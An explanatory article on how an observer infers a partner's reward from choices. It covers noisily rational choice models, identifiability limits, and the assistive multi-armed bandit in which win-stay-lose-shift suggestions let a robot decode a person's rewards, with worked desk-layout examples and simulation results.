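# Signalling Reward Through Behaviour: How Informative Actions Help a Cooperating Observer

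## How an observer infers reward from choices

An agent signals its reward through behaviour when it chooses actions partly to show a partner what it values. Researchers study this in several fields: inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour), the economics of choice, the psychology of teaching, and human-robot collaboration. The basic difficulty in all of them is that an observer can see an agent's actions but not its reward.

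*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who is organising a desk and does not yet know which layout suits them. They try one layout, work at it for a while, then try another. A personal robot is helping them, but it sees only which layouts they choose, not how comfortable they find each one. If the robot assumes the person already knows their own taste, it will conclude that they like best whatever they use most, which may be wrong while they are still experimenting. If it allows for the experimenting, it has a better chance of working out what they like, and may even suggest a layout they would never have tried. In this example, the person is the signaller, the agent whose reward is being inferred, and the robot is the observer, the partner that sees the actions but not the rewards.

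### Rewards, policies and bandits

A reward function assigns a value to each outcome for the signaller. A goal is an outcome the signaller is trying to reach, and we can write it as a reward function that gives reward only for that outcome. A policy gives the probability that the signaller will take each available action in each state of the world. "Intention" is a looser word, which Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, use for what an observer ascribes to an agent after watching it behave. They also distinguish doubt about an agent's goal from doubt about its plan for reaching a known goal, and use "legibility" only for behaviour that reduces doubt about the goal.

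In its simplest form, the desk problem is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") whose average payoffs they do not know at the start. Each pull gives a partly random reward, and the player learns only about the arm they pulled. Trying a doubtful arm may therefore reduce reward now but increase it by more later. Regret is the gap between the average payoff of the best arm and that of the arm pulled, added up over all rounds. If the best layout is worth 8 units of comfort a day and another is worth 5, three days at the worse one add 9 units of regret. Chan and colleagues cite the standard result that, for any strategy, there are payoffs on which expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

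### From a choice to a belief

To get from actions to rewards, the observer needs an assumption that links them. If people always took the best option, one choice would show which option was best, and one slip would wreck the inference. The usual assumption is milder. It treats the signaller as noisily optimal, choosing better options more often than worse ones, and in its most common form the probability of an action *a* under a reward function *R* is

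P(a | R) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action *b*. In tasks with many steps, the long-run value of the action takes the place of R(a): the reward now plus whatever the signaller can expect to collect afterwards. The number β sets how sharply choices follow value. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choice, and as β goes to infinity the signaller always takes the best option.

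*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential rule by assuming only that a person does well enough on average, without being perfect. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential rule is the one that adds no further assumptions about the person. One limit of the rule is that adding a third desk layout cannot change the ratio in which the person picks the first two, even though a near-copy of the first would presumably be picked mostly in place of the first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as one in which people maximise randomly shifted values. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the exponential rule remains the standard model for learning reward from people's preferences between AI outputs, usually with a single fixed β.

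Given the rule, Bayes' theorem does the rest. The observer starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and, after seeing action *a*, moves to

P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / Σ P(a | R′) × P(R′).

Suppose a desk can go by the window or by the wall, and the robot considers two possible reward functions. One assigns 1 to the window and 0 to the wall, and the other reverses these values. The robot gives each reward function a probability of 0.5 and assumes β = 2. A person who prefers the window then chooses it with probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88, and a person who prefers the wall chooses the window with probability 0.12. If the person picks the window, the robot's probability that they prefer it rises from 0.50 to (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88. A second window choice raises it to 0.98.

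With β = 0.5, the first choice would have moved the belief only to 0.62. How much the robot learns from an action therefore depends on how reliable it assumes the person is, and overestimating that reliability is dangerous. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person prefers the wall but took the window by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 2 still assigns their true preference a probability of 12 per cent, while one that assumes β = 5 assigns it less than 1 per cent.

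### What choices cannot settle

More data does not always let the observer identify the exact reward function, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Some of these functions differ only in the units and zero point used to measure reward. For example, Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same best actions everywhere, because the second list is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3.

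The exponential rule shows why. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer that does not know β cannot tell a strong preference from a weaker one followed more consistently. It can recover differences in reward. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in value, in units where β is 1. In the desk example, ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, and dividing by β = 2 recovers the difference of 1 between window and wall.

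This works only because the person makes mistakes. Someone who never erred would choose the window whether they liked it slightly more or vastly more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons can reveal the size of a preference, while noiseless ones reveal only its order. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The need for data matters a good deal because mistakes become rare as the gap in reward grows. At β = 2, a person picks the worse layout about 12 times in 100 when the gap is 1, once in 400 when it is 3, and once in 3,000 when it is 4, so a robot watching a desk will not see enough choices to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 4.

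*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when payoffs are random, a signaller who acts on expected reward gives information only about that expectation. From such a signaller's choices, an observer cannot distinguish a layout that is pleasant every day from one that is delightful on half the days and dull on the rest if their averages match.

Tasks with several steps add a further ambiguity. We can assign any number to each state, then change the signaller's reward for each action by adding the current state's number and subtracting the next state's number, suitably discounted, without changing the signaller's behaviour. Over any course of action these changes cancel, except for the starting state's number, which the signaller cannot affect. For example, a person who gets up to fetch a lamp may enjoy the walk or may want the light, and an observer cannot tell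 which from the walk alone. As Kang summarises it, an observer can learn from behaviour which actions look better in a given state, but not how much of their appeal is immediate reward and how much is what comes later.

One way to resolve this ambiguity is to fix a reference point. Econometricians who model when a bus company replaces its engines take the payoff from replacement as given and measure other payoffs relative to it. Another way is to watch the same agent in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, and Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design the environments needs only a few. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the practical case where demonstrations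 are hard to collect and the observer must choose the most informative environments.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the observer's task. Skalse and colleagues call it unproblematic when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. A robot can ignore the units if it only has to set up the better layout, but it needs them to judge whether the extra comfort justifies buying a new desk.

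### Counting information in bits

Comparing signals requires a measure of how much the observer learns from an action. Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of 1 bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no question, while a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces the entropy of another. A witness who always reports the fair coin correctly supplies 1 bit, and one who guesses supplies 0. A witness who is right 88 per cent of the time supplies about 0.47 bits, leaving about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

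The robot starts by giving the window and the wall equal probability. At β = 2, one choice by the person at the desk gives it 0.47 bits of information on average. At β = 0.5, where the person chooses more randomly, one choice gives it only 0.04 bits. An observer can also use this measure to decide which demonstrations to request. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner requests the ones that will most reduce the entropy of its belief about the reward.

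### Signallers who are still finding out

The calculation so far assumes that the person knows what they like. Suppose instead that they spend three days at the window, find it increasingly uncomfortable, and move to the wall on the fourth. A robot that applies the update above, with β = 2, counts three choices for the window and one for the wall, and becomes 98 per cent sure that they prefer the window layout, even though they have just abandoned it. A robot that knows they are still learning what they like would give the move far more weight.

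Chan and colleagues measured this error in simulation. Their observer watched a signaller make five choices in a four-armed bandit, then estimated the payoffs. Its score was the log-density that its final belief assigned to the true payoffs, measured so that an observer that ignored the choices would score 0. When the signaller mostly pulled the arm with the best record so far, an observer that modelled this learning correctly scored 0.49, while one that assumed the signaller was a noisily optimal expert scored −0.23, which is worse than ignoring the choices.

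The choice rule needs changing for signallers who are still learning the reward, because it describes errors and not learning, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They replace the true reward in the formula with the signaller's current estimate, which gets closer to the true reward over time. The observer then learns from any one action what the signaller believes about the reward. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, give the example of watching a friend play slot machines. Without further information, the friend's choices reveal what the friend believes the machines pay, which may be wrong.

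The demonstrator's learning also helps the observer. An expert who pulls the best arm from the first round shows only that the other arms are worse. A learner who tries an arm, persists with it and then gives it up shows something about how much worse it is. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that this process of improvement "leaks information".

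### Leaks and deliberate signals

Behaviour can reveal information without any intention to inform. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) adopts an older definition of implicit communication as information "inherent in behavior but which is not deliberately communicated", and contrasts it with communication in which the sender aims to share something specific. Actions can also inform deliberately. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) observes that a movement can carry an implicit message whether or not its designer intended it. A workable test for intention is whether the signaller would have acted differently with no one watching.

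*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models the difference between doing a task and showing it to an observer. For example, a cook washes their hands after touching raw chicken, and when teaching a novice, also makes sure the novice sees it. In the model, a signaller who is only doing the task follows the noisily optimal rule. A signaller who is showing it works out what the observer would conclude from each possible demonstration, and favours those that would leave the observer most confident of the true reward. The same logic applies to teaching by example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely if even numbers are drawn at random with replacement, but a pupil who sees the first may well decide that "even" means "two".

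Ho and colleagues' formula for showing has no term for effort, but effort matters outside the model because a single movement often has to serve two purposes. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes body movements that serve a practical and a communicative intention at once. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) mentions two people carrying a table, one of whom pushes it in a certain direction to signal where it should go. The clearest push need not be the easiest way to carry the table. A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift, keeping a desk layout after a good day and leaving it after a bad one, shows the robot plainly how each day went. Without the robot's help, though, they would keep leaving the best layout. In an assistance game, both players receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function,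 so both share any such loss and whatever the observer gains by understanding. Can a signaller make its reward readable by choosing deliberately, and how much reward does it have to give up to do so?

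## Staying after a reward and switching after a disappointment

In some settings a signaller can reveal every reward it receives without earning less reward. Chan and colleagues describe one such setting, the assistive bandit. It is an ordinary bandit, except that the signaller receives the rewards and the observer pulls the arms.

1. The signaller suggests an arm. It knows which arms the observer has pulled so far and what each pull paid.
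2. The observer sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It knows every suggestion and every arm it has pulled, but none of the rewards.
3. The signaller sees which arm the observer pulled, and receives the reward.

Neither party knows the average payoffs at the start, and both want to maximize the total reward. At the desk, the person names a layout each morning, the robot sets up that layout or another one, and the person finds out during the day how comfortable it is.

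The observer can ignore a suggestion, so the suggestion affects the reward only through what the observer does with it. Messages like this, which carry no penalty to send and change nothing by themselves, are called "cheap talk", a term that *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses for the messages between its simulated agents.

### Decoding the rule

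Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0. A signaller who follows win-stay-lose-shift suggests the arm the observer has just pulled if it gave a reward of 1, and otherwise suggests one of the other arms at random. The rule depends on the arm the observer pulled, even if the signaller had suggested a different one.

If the robot set up the window layout yesterday, the person will always suggest the window again today after a good day and a different layout after a bad one. Because the robot knows which layout it set up, it can tell from today's suggestion whether yesterday was good or bad. There are four layouts, and after a bad day the person picks one of the other three at random, so the robot learns nothing more from which one they pick.

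The table follows the person and the robot for eight days. The robot estimates the average for each layout from its good and bad days, using the method in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011). It starts by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after each day its estimate for a layout is (good days + 1) / (days used + 2). The robot alternates between the layouts for four days and then sets up whichever has the higher estimate.

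| Day | Person suggests | Robot works out | Estimate: window | Estimate: wall | Robot sets up | How the day goes (only the person knows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wall | Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | Window | Good |
| 2 | Window | Day 1 was good | 0.67 | 0.50 | Wall | Bad |
| 3 | Window | Day 2 was bad | 0.67 | 0.33 | Window | Good |
| 4 | Window | Day 3 was good | 0.75 | 0.33 | Wall | Good |
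| 5 | Wall | Day 4 was good | 0.75 | 0.50 | Window | Bad |
| 6 | Wall | Day 5 was bad | 0.60 | 0.50 | Window | Good |
| 7 | Window | Day 6 was good | 0.67 | 0.50 | Window | Good |
| 8 | Window | Day 7 was good | 0.71 | 0.50 | Window | Good |

The person suggests the window on both day 2 and day 3, but the two suggestions have opposite meanings. On day 2 the robot had just used the window, so the person is staying after a good day. On day 3 the robot had just used the wall, so the person is switching after a bad one. A robot that didn't remember its own choices could not tell the two suggestions apart.

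On day 6, the person suggests moving the desk to the wall because they have just had a disappointing day at the window. The robot treats the suggestion as a report of one bad day instead of obeying it. It lowers its estimate for the window from 0.75 to 0.60 but leaves the desk there because 0.60 is still higher than its estimate for the wall.

### What the rule costs a signaller alone

Win-stay-lose-shift is one of the oldest bandit strategies. Robbins analysed it in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952) for two biased coins, where the player earns a dollar for each head. Suppose the window gives a good day 80 per cent of the time and the wall 40 per cent, and the person follows the rule with no robot to help. They leave the window after 20 per cent of their days there, so an average spell there lasts five days. They leave the wall after 60 per cent of their days there,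 so an average spell there lasts 1⅔ days. They therefore spend 5 / (5 + 1⅔), or 75 per cent, of their time at the window.

Their average reward is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 a day. Always using the window would earn 0.8, so they lose 0.1 a day. Robbins's general formula gives the same answer. If the coins pay with probabilities *a* and *b*, the long-run success rate is

(a + b − 2ab) / (2 − a − b),

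which is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 here. The loss is never more than about 0.17 a round, and it reaches that level when one coin never pays and the other pays about 59 per cent of the time. A player who picked a coin at random and kept it would lose 0.2 a round on average with the window and the wall, and up to 0.5 in the worst case. Win-stay-lose-shift is thus a reasonable rule for someone who can remember only one day.

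The loss never shrinks. After a year of good days at the window, a single bad one still sends the person to the wall, because the rule uses only the latest outcome. According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, the optimal strategy also stays after a success, but unlike Robbins's rule, it does not switch after every failure. Robbins also gave a rule whose average loss does vanish. It reserves certain rounds, which become rarer over time, for trying each coin, and in all the others it plays the coin with the better average so far.

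The gap between the two kinds of rule becomes very large over many rounds. Agrawal and Goyal quote a logarithmic lower bound on regret for strategies that do well whatever the payoffs. When the average payoffs are 0.8 and 0.4, this bound is, in the long run, about 1.05 times the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 7 units after 1,000 rounds and 10 after 10,000. Win-stay-lose-shift loses 100 units after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000.

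### Matching the best bandit player

Chan and colleagues' Proposition 5 states that an observer paired with a win-stay-lose-shift signaller can achieve the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit. The proof relies on the fact that any bandit strategy chooses the next arm using only the arms pulled so far and their rewards. The observer pulled those arms itself and has decoded their rewards, so it can pull exactly the arms that the best strategy would choose.

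The signaller makes each suggestion after seeing the last reward and before the observer pulls the next arm, so the observer never acts on out-of-date information. The only reward the observer cannot decode is the final round's, and by then it has no decisions left to make.

The pair cannot do better than the best ordinary player. As Chan and colleagues point out, the observer learns about the payoffs only through the signaller, so it can never know more about them than a player who saw the same rewards directly. With average payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, a signaller who loses 0.1 a day alone can belong to a team whose average daily loss falls towards zero. The signaller needs to remember only yesterday, because the observer keeps the longer record, estimates the payoffs and plans the exploration. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a trained observer came close to matching the best ordinary player.

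A person following win-stay-lose-shift never settles on one arm. This makes the rule a weak way to play, but it also makes every suggestion after the first equally easy to decode, however long the game lasts. A good learner gradually settles on one arm, and its choices then reveal little about the latest rewards. Petriconi and colleagues show that recovering a learner's estimates from its choices becomes unstable once it plays one arm almost all the time, because many different estimates would produce nearly the same behaviour. They therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

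An observer should not assume that a signaller who is easy to read is also learning well. The choices of a solitary win-stay-lose-shift player reveal every reward, but its average regret does not shrink to zero. This violates an assumption of one of the two models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use to predict a learner's preferences.

Proposition 5 also depends on the observer knowing the rule and being free to overrule the suggestions. A robot that carries out every suggestion gets the same 0.7 a day as the solitary player, and one that applies the wrong decoding rule may do worse. If the person's own choices took effect, as when the two take turns, each unnecessary switch would again lower the expected reward.

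### The bare code

Chan and colleagues mention a simpler strategy, in which the signaller suggests arm 0 after a reward of 0 and arm 1 after a reward of 1, whichever arm the observer has just pulled. These suggestions encode the last reward and make no sense as attempts to choose a good arm. An observer that knows the code can match the best bandit player, just as it can with win-stay-lose-shift.

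The bare code and win-stay-lose-shift differ when the observer does not know that it is reading a code. Suppose the robot simply carries out each suggestion. If arm 1 is the window and arm 0 the wall, a person using the bare code spends two-thirds of their days at the window and averages a reward of about 0.67 a day. With the labels reversed, they average about 0.57, less than the 0.6 they would get by picking a layout at random each morning. Win-stay-lose-shift averages 0.7 whatever the labels. With four layouts, a person using the bare code would never suggest two of them, so with an obedient robot they would never try those two.

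Bandit players can communicate through an arbitrary code even when their actions have real consequences. In *SIC-MMAB*, Boursier and Perchet (2018) study several players who pull arms at the same time and cannot talk, but can detect when they collide on the same arm. Their algorithm makes players collide on purpose to share what they have learned, which reduces their reward by a negligible amount. The team does as well as it would under central control, which earlier lower bounds had seemed to rule out. Boursier and Perchet call this "hacking" the standard model, and it motivates them to study a version in which players cannot detect collisions.

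A similar objection applies to the bare code, which meets the goal of the assistive bandit only because the two parties have agreed in advance to use suggestions for another purpose. Win-stay-lose-shift is less open to this objection because a person might follow it for ordinary reasons, though experiments would need to test whether people do.

### Signal or by-product

A person who follows win-stay-lose-shift makes the same choices whether or not a robot is watching, so the rule fails the test for deliberate signalling. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a related distinction between signals and cues. A signal functions to change the receiver's behaviour in a way that benefits the sender. A cue is useful to others, but the sender typically neither intends it nor gains from it, as when a wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch. Someone who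 changes layouts purely out of disappointment is giving the robot cues.

The assistive bandit complicates this a little, because the person does address each suggestion to the robot. They mean it as a request for a particular layout, but it also gives the robot useful information about yesterday, even if the person doesn't realise this.

The same suggestions would be deliberate signals if the person could use a strategy that works better when playing alone, but chose win-stay-lose-shift because the robot could read it. Chan and colleagues fix the signaller's rule in advance and examine only how well an observer can respond, so their model cannot distinguish the two cases. Proposition 5 therefore shows that informative behaviour helps a team, but not that a signaller would choose it.

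No team can beat the best ordinary player, so once the observer decodes win-stay-lose-shift perfectly, the signaller would gain nothing by changing its rule. The same is true of a team that uses the bare code, and of one in which the signaller plays the best bandit strategy and the observer copies it. Wanting the same reward therefore does not determine which of these a team will use. Similarly, in the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969, any signal can come to stand for any state of the world if sender and receiver want the same thing. Win-stay-lose-shift has the practical advantage of working tolerably well before the observer understands it.

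Statistical evidence cannot show whether a signal is intended. Lowe and colleagues distinguish "positive signaling", where an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or done, from "positive listening", where the messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel and found cases in which an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on its partner. The messages had become informative as a side effect of training. Win-stay-lose-shift is also positive signalling even if the robot ignores it, but the benefit in Proposition 5 requires positive listening too.

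### Graded rewards

Chan and colleagues prove Proposition 5 for rewards of 0 or 1 and a signaller who never makes mistakes. The derivations in the rest of this section are not in their paper, but use steps from other work on bandits.

Suppose first that comfort can take any value between 0 and 1. The person could then stay with probability equal to the day's reward and shift otherwise. They would stay nine times in ten after a day worth 0.9, and half the time after a day worth 0.5. If a layout gives these two kinds of day equally often, its average reward is 0.7, and the person stays after 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the days they spend there. In general, the probability of staying after using a layout equals its average reward, so the robot can estimate each average from how often the person stays.

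Agrawal and Goyal use the same conversion to extend proofs about win-or-lose bandits to graded ones. Their player sees a graded reward, flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the reward, and learns only from the result of the flip. In the assistive bandit, the conversion instead gives the observer a win-or-lose bandit with the same average rewards, and the observer can match the best player of that bandit.

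A robot that counts stays cannot always match a player who sees the graded rewards. If a layout were worth exactly 0.7 every day, the player would see that value on the first day, while the robot's estimate would typically still be off by about 0.05 after 100 days. Still, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, find that the loss is usually modest. They study sensors that report rewards to a central learner, and show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, sending a single random bit of this kind keeps the same form of regret guarantee as sending the full reward. The method works less well when rewards could range widely but in practice vary little. If they could lie anywhere from −100 to 100 but usually varied by about 1, the guarantee would be about a hundred times weaker.

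For such cases, Hanna and colleagues designed a code that uses about 3.4 bits per reward on average and keeps regret within a factor of 1.5 of what full reporting achieves. They also show that the conditions behind this guarantee require at least 2.2 bits. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) points out that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other one-bit methods might still work. A choice among eight desk layouts could carry 3 bits, but win-stay-lose-shift sends only one. A bare code has an advantage here because it can use every arm as a separate symbol.

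A signaller with a better memory can do more with one bit. *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) models a leader who chooses an arm and a follower at that arm who sees a graded reward and sends back one bit. The follower keeps a running average and sends a rounded version of it, one binary digit per pull. It uses more digits, and so rounds less, as the pulls add up. In the long run the leader's regret is no higher, in proportion, than if it had seen every reward in full. A person suggesting desk layouts could hardly do this, but the result shows that random staying loses accuracy because the rule is simple, not because the signal is limited to one bit.

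The simple version depends on the randomness. A more natural rule might be to shift whenever the day's reward falls below some standard, say 0.5. The robot would then learn how often each layout meets the standard, which can rank the layouts wrongly. A layout worth 0.6 every day would never cause a shift. A layout worth 1 on 80 per cent of days and 0.4 on the rest has a higher average, 0.88, but the person would leave it after one day in five. A robot that counted stays would choose the first layout.

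### A signaller who makes mistakes

Now suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 again, but that with probability *e* the person does the opposite of what the rule requires. They stay if the day was good and they follow the rule, or if it was bad and they slip. For a layout with average reward μ, the probability of staying is therefore

μ(1 − e) + (1 − μ)e = e + (1 − 2e)μ.

As long as *e* is below one half, a layout with a higher average also has a higher stay rate. The robot can no longer be certain how any particular day went, but it can still find the best layout by treating each stay as a reward of 1 and each shift as a reward of 0. It needs to know *e* only to estimate the averages themselves.

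Mistakes slow the observer down because they bring the stay rates closer together. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies the same kind of noise when people add it on purpose. Users of a recommender system randomly flip some of their ratings so that no single rating reveals their true opinion, and the system knows the probability of a flip, e. The main term in the paper's upper bound on regret is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)².

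| Probability of a mistake | Stay rate at the window (average 0.8) | Stay rate at the wall (average 0.4) | Main term of the regret bound, relative to no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No learning possible |

All this assumes that mistakes are equally common at every layout. Suppose the window gives a good day 80 per cent of the time and a desk in the corner 70 per cent, but the person gets restless at the window and moves on after 30 per cent of good days there. Their stay rate is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 at the window and 0.70 in the corner, so a robot that counted stays would choose the corner. Gajane and colleagues' method allows each arm to have its own error rates, provided the observer knows them. A robot that knew how often the person left the window after a good day could divide 0.56 by 0.7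 to recover the window's true average of 0.8.

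## How much information the partner needs, and what teams gained in simulation

An observer can find the best arm without decoding every reward. Proposition 6 in Chan and colleagues' paper sets a minimum on what it does need to learn. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best at the start, and that by some round the observer pulls a wrong arm with probability at most *f*. The signaller's suggestions up to that round must then carry at least

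(1 − f) log N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best, with logarithms to base 2.

### Deriving the minimum

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard tool for showing that no method can succeed on too little data. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. Suppose the robot has set up a desk layout, and we can question someone who knows which layout is best. We first ask whether the robot chose correctly. The yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit of information. If the robot was wrong, which happens at most a fraction *f* of the time, we also ask which of the other N − 1 layouts is best. That answer gives at most log(N − 1) bits.

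The two answers remove all the uncertainty left after the robot's choice, so that uncertainty was at most 1 + f log(N − 1) bits, which is no more than 1 + f log N. The uncertainty at the start was log N bits, so the robot's choice must contain at least log N − f log N − 1 bits of information about the best layout, which is the bound. The suggestions behind the choice must contain at least as much, because the choice cannot contain more information than they do.

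With four layouts, the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. To be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, it needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits of information. With two layouts, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Information can't be negative, so the bound doesn't set a useful minimum.

The trouble comes from rounding. The derivation counts a full bit for the first question, but if the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, the answer is worth only 0.47 bits. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the unrounded form when there are two options:

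log N − H(f) − f log(N − 1),

where H(f) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" with probability *f*. The unrounded minimum is higher in every case.

| Number of layouts | Wrong at most 10% of the time: simple bound | Wrong at most 10% of the time: unrounded | Wrong at most 1% of the time: simple bound | Wrong at most 1% of the time: unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | 0.53 bits | No limit | 0.92 bits |
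| 4 | 0.80 bits | 1.37 bits | 0.98 bits | 1.90 bits |
| 8 | 1.70 bits | 2.25 bits | 1.97 bits | 2.89 bits |

Meeting the bound is necessary but does not guarantee success. A signal that narrows the best of four layouts down to two carries 1 bit, which is more than 0.8, but the robot must still guess between the two and will be wrong half the time. The unrounded form has the same limitation. A signal that names the best layout 70 per cent of the time, and is blank otherwise, carries 1.4 bits, but a robot that guesses when the signal is blank will be wrong 22.5 per cent of the time rather than 10.

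The person also has to learn which layout is best before their suggestions can convey it. Those suggestions depend on the days the person has had, so they cannot carry more information about the best layout than those days do. If the robot keeps setting up the same layout, even a perfect code will not help it compare the others. Chan and colleagues conclude that to achieve logarithmic regret, an observer must make sure the team tries every arm often enough, rather than always pulling the one that currently looks best.

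The bound treats all wrong arms alike, but regret depends on how much worse each one is. Scarlett and Cevher give a version for an observer that only has to come close to the right answer. If eight layouts form four pairs, and the two in each pair are almost equally comfortable, the robot only needs to find the right pair. The simple bound for a 10 per cent error then falls from 1.7 bits to 0.8, the same as for four layouts.

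### Five learners and a trained observer

Chan and colleagues' 2019 paper tested teams in simulation on a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. At the start of each game, the computer drew each arm's probability of giving a 1 at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A player who always pulled the best arm would collect a total reward of 40 on average, and one who pulled arms at random would collect 25, so random play has a regret of 15.

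The signallers were programs that followed one of five learning rules. The observer was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. In each round it received the arm it had last pulled and the signaller's new suggestion, and produced a probability of pulling each arm. Chan and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, using 100 batches of 5,000 games. Training used the rewards to improve the network, but the network never received them as input. The researchers then averaged the results over 100,000 games.

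| Signaller's rule | How it picks a suggestion | Reward gained by adding the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Stays after a reward of 1, otherwise switches at random | 3.75 |
| Upper credible limit | Favours arms with a high optimistic estimate, with some noise | 2.43 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Picks the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm 10% of the time | 2.13 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far | 0.60 |
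| Gittins index | Follows a near-optimal plan for balancing exploration and reward | −0.71 |

Win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with the observer's help and about 7.25 without it (3.5 plus the gain of 3.75), so the observer roughly halved the regret. The best unassisted player, which used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. In principle, an observer that decodes every reward can match the best possible player, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training.

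The paper gives the same explanation for the negative figure. An observer could avoid any loss by pulling whichever arm the Gittins player suggested, so a loss of 0.71 means training failed to find even this simple policy. The other gains may also be smaller than a perfect observer would achieve.

With the epsilon-greedy signaller, the observer did more than filter out random suggestions. This signaller makes about five random suggestions in 50 rounds, and a random arm yields 0.3 units less than the best one on average. Replacing all five with the best arm would add only about 1.5 units. The observer gained 2.13, so it must also have improved on some of the suggestions that the signaller based on its record.

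The assisted Gittins player had a regret of about 3.9, compared with 3.5 for assisted win-stay-lose-shift, so the team with the stronger player did worse. This particular reversal depends on imperfect training, because an ideal observer would do at least as well with the Gittins player by copying it. It still matters in practice, because observers are seldom ideal and it may be easier to train one for a player whose actions are easy to decode.

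A study with people, in which the roles were reversed, also found that good players do not always make good partners. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play bandits with six arms and 30 pulls. A program suggested arms, and the person decided which to pull. Two programs had regrets of 22 and 23 when playing alone, but people paired with the first did better by an average of 6 points. A third program had a regret of 36 alone, yet its teams did about as well as those of the program with a regret of 23.

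The participants named their choice before seeing the suggestion, and they switched to the suggested arm only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once a game. The suggestions seemed to work more slowly, by changing which arms people chose in later rounds. Such an adviser has to persuade its partner, whereas the observer in an assistive bandit can immediately act on what it has learned.

### Does more information mean less regret?

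Proposition 6 implies that a team needs enough information to succeed, but not that each additional bit will lower its regret. Chan and colleagues compared about a dozen signallers, including versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness. For each signaller, they measured the mutual information between the best arm and its first five actions, as well as the assisted team's regret. The correlation between the two was −0.82, so teams tended to have lower regret when the signaller's early actions revealed more about the best arm.

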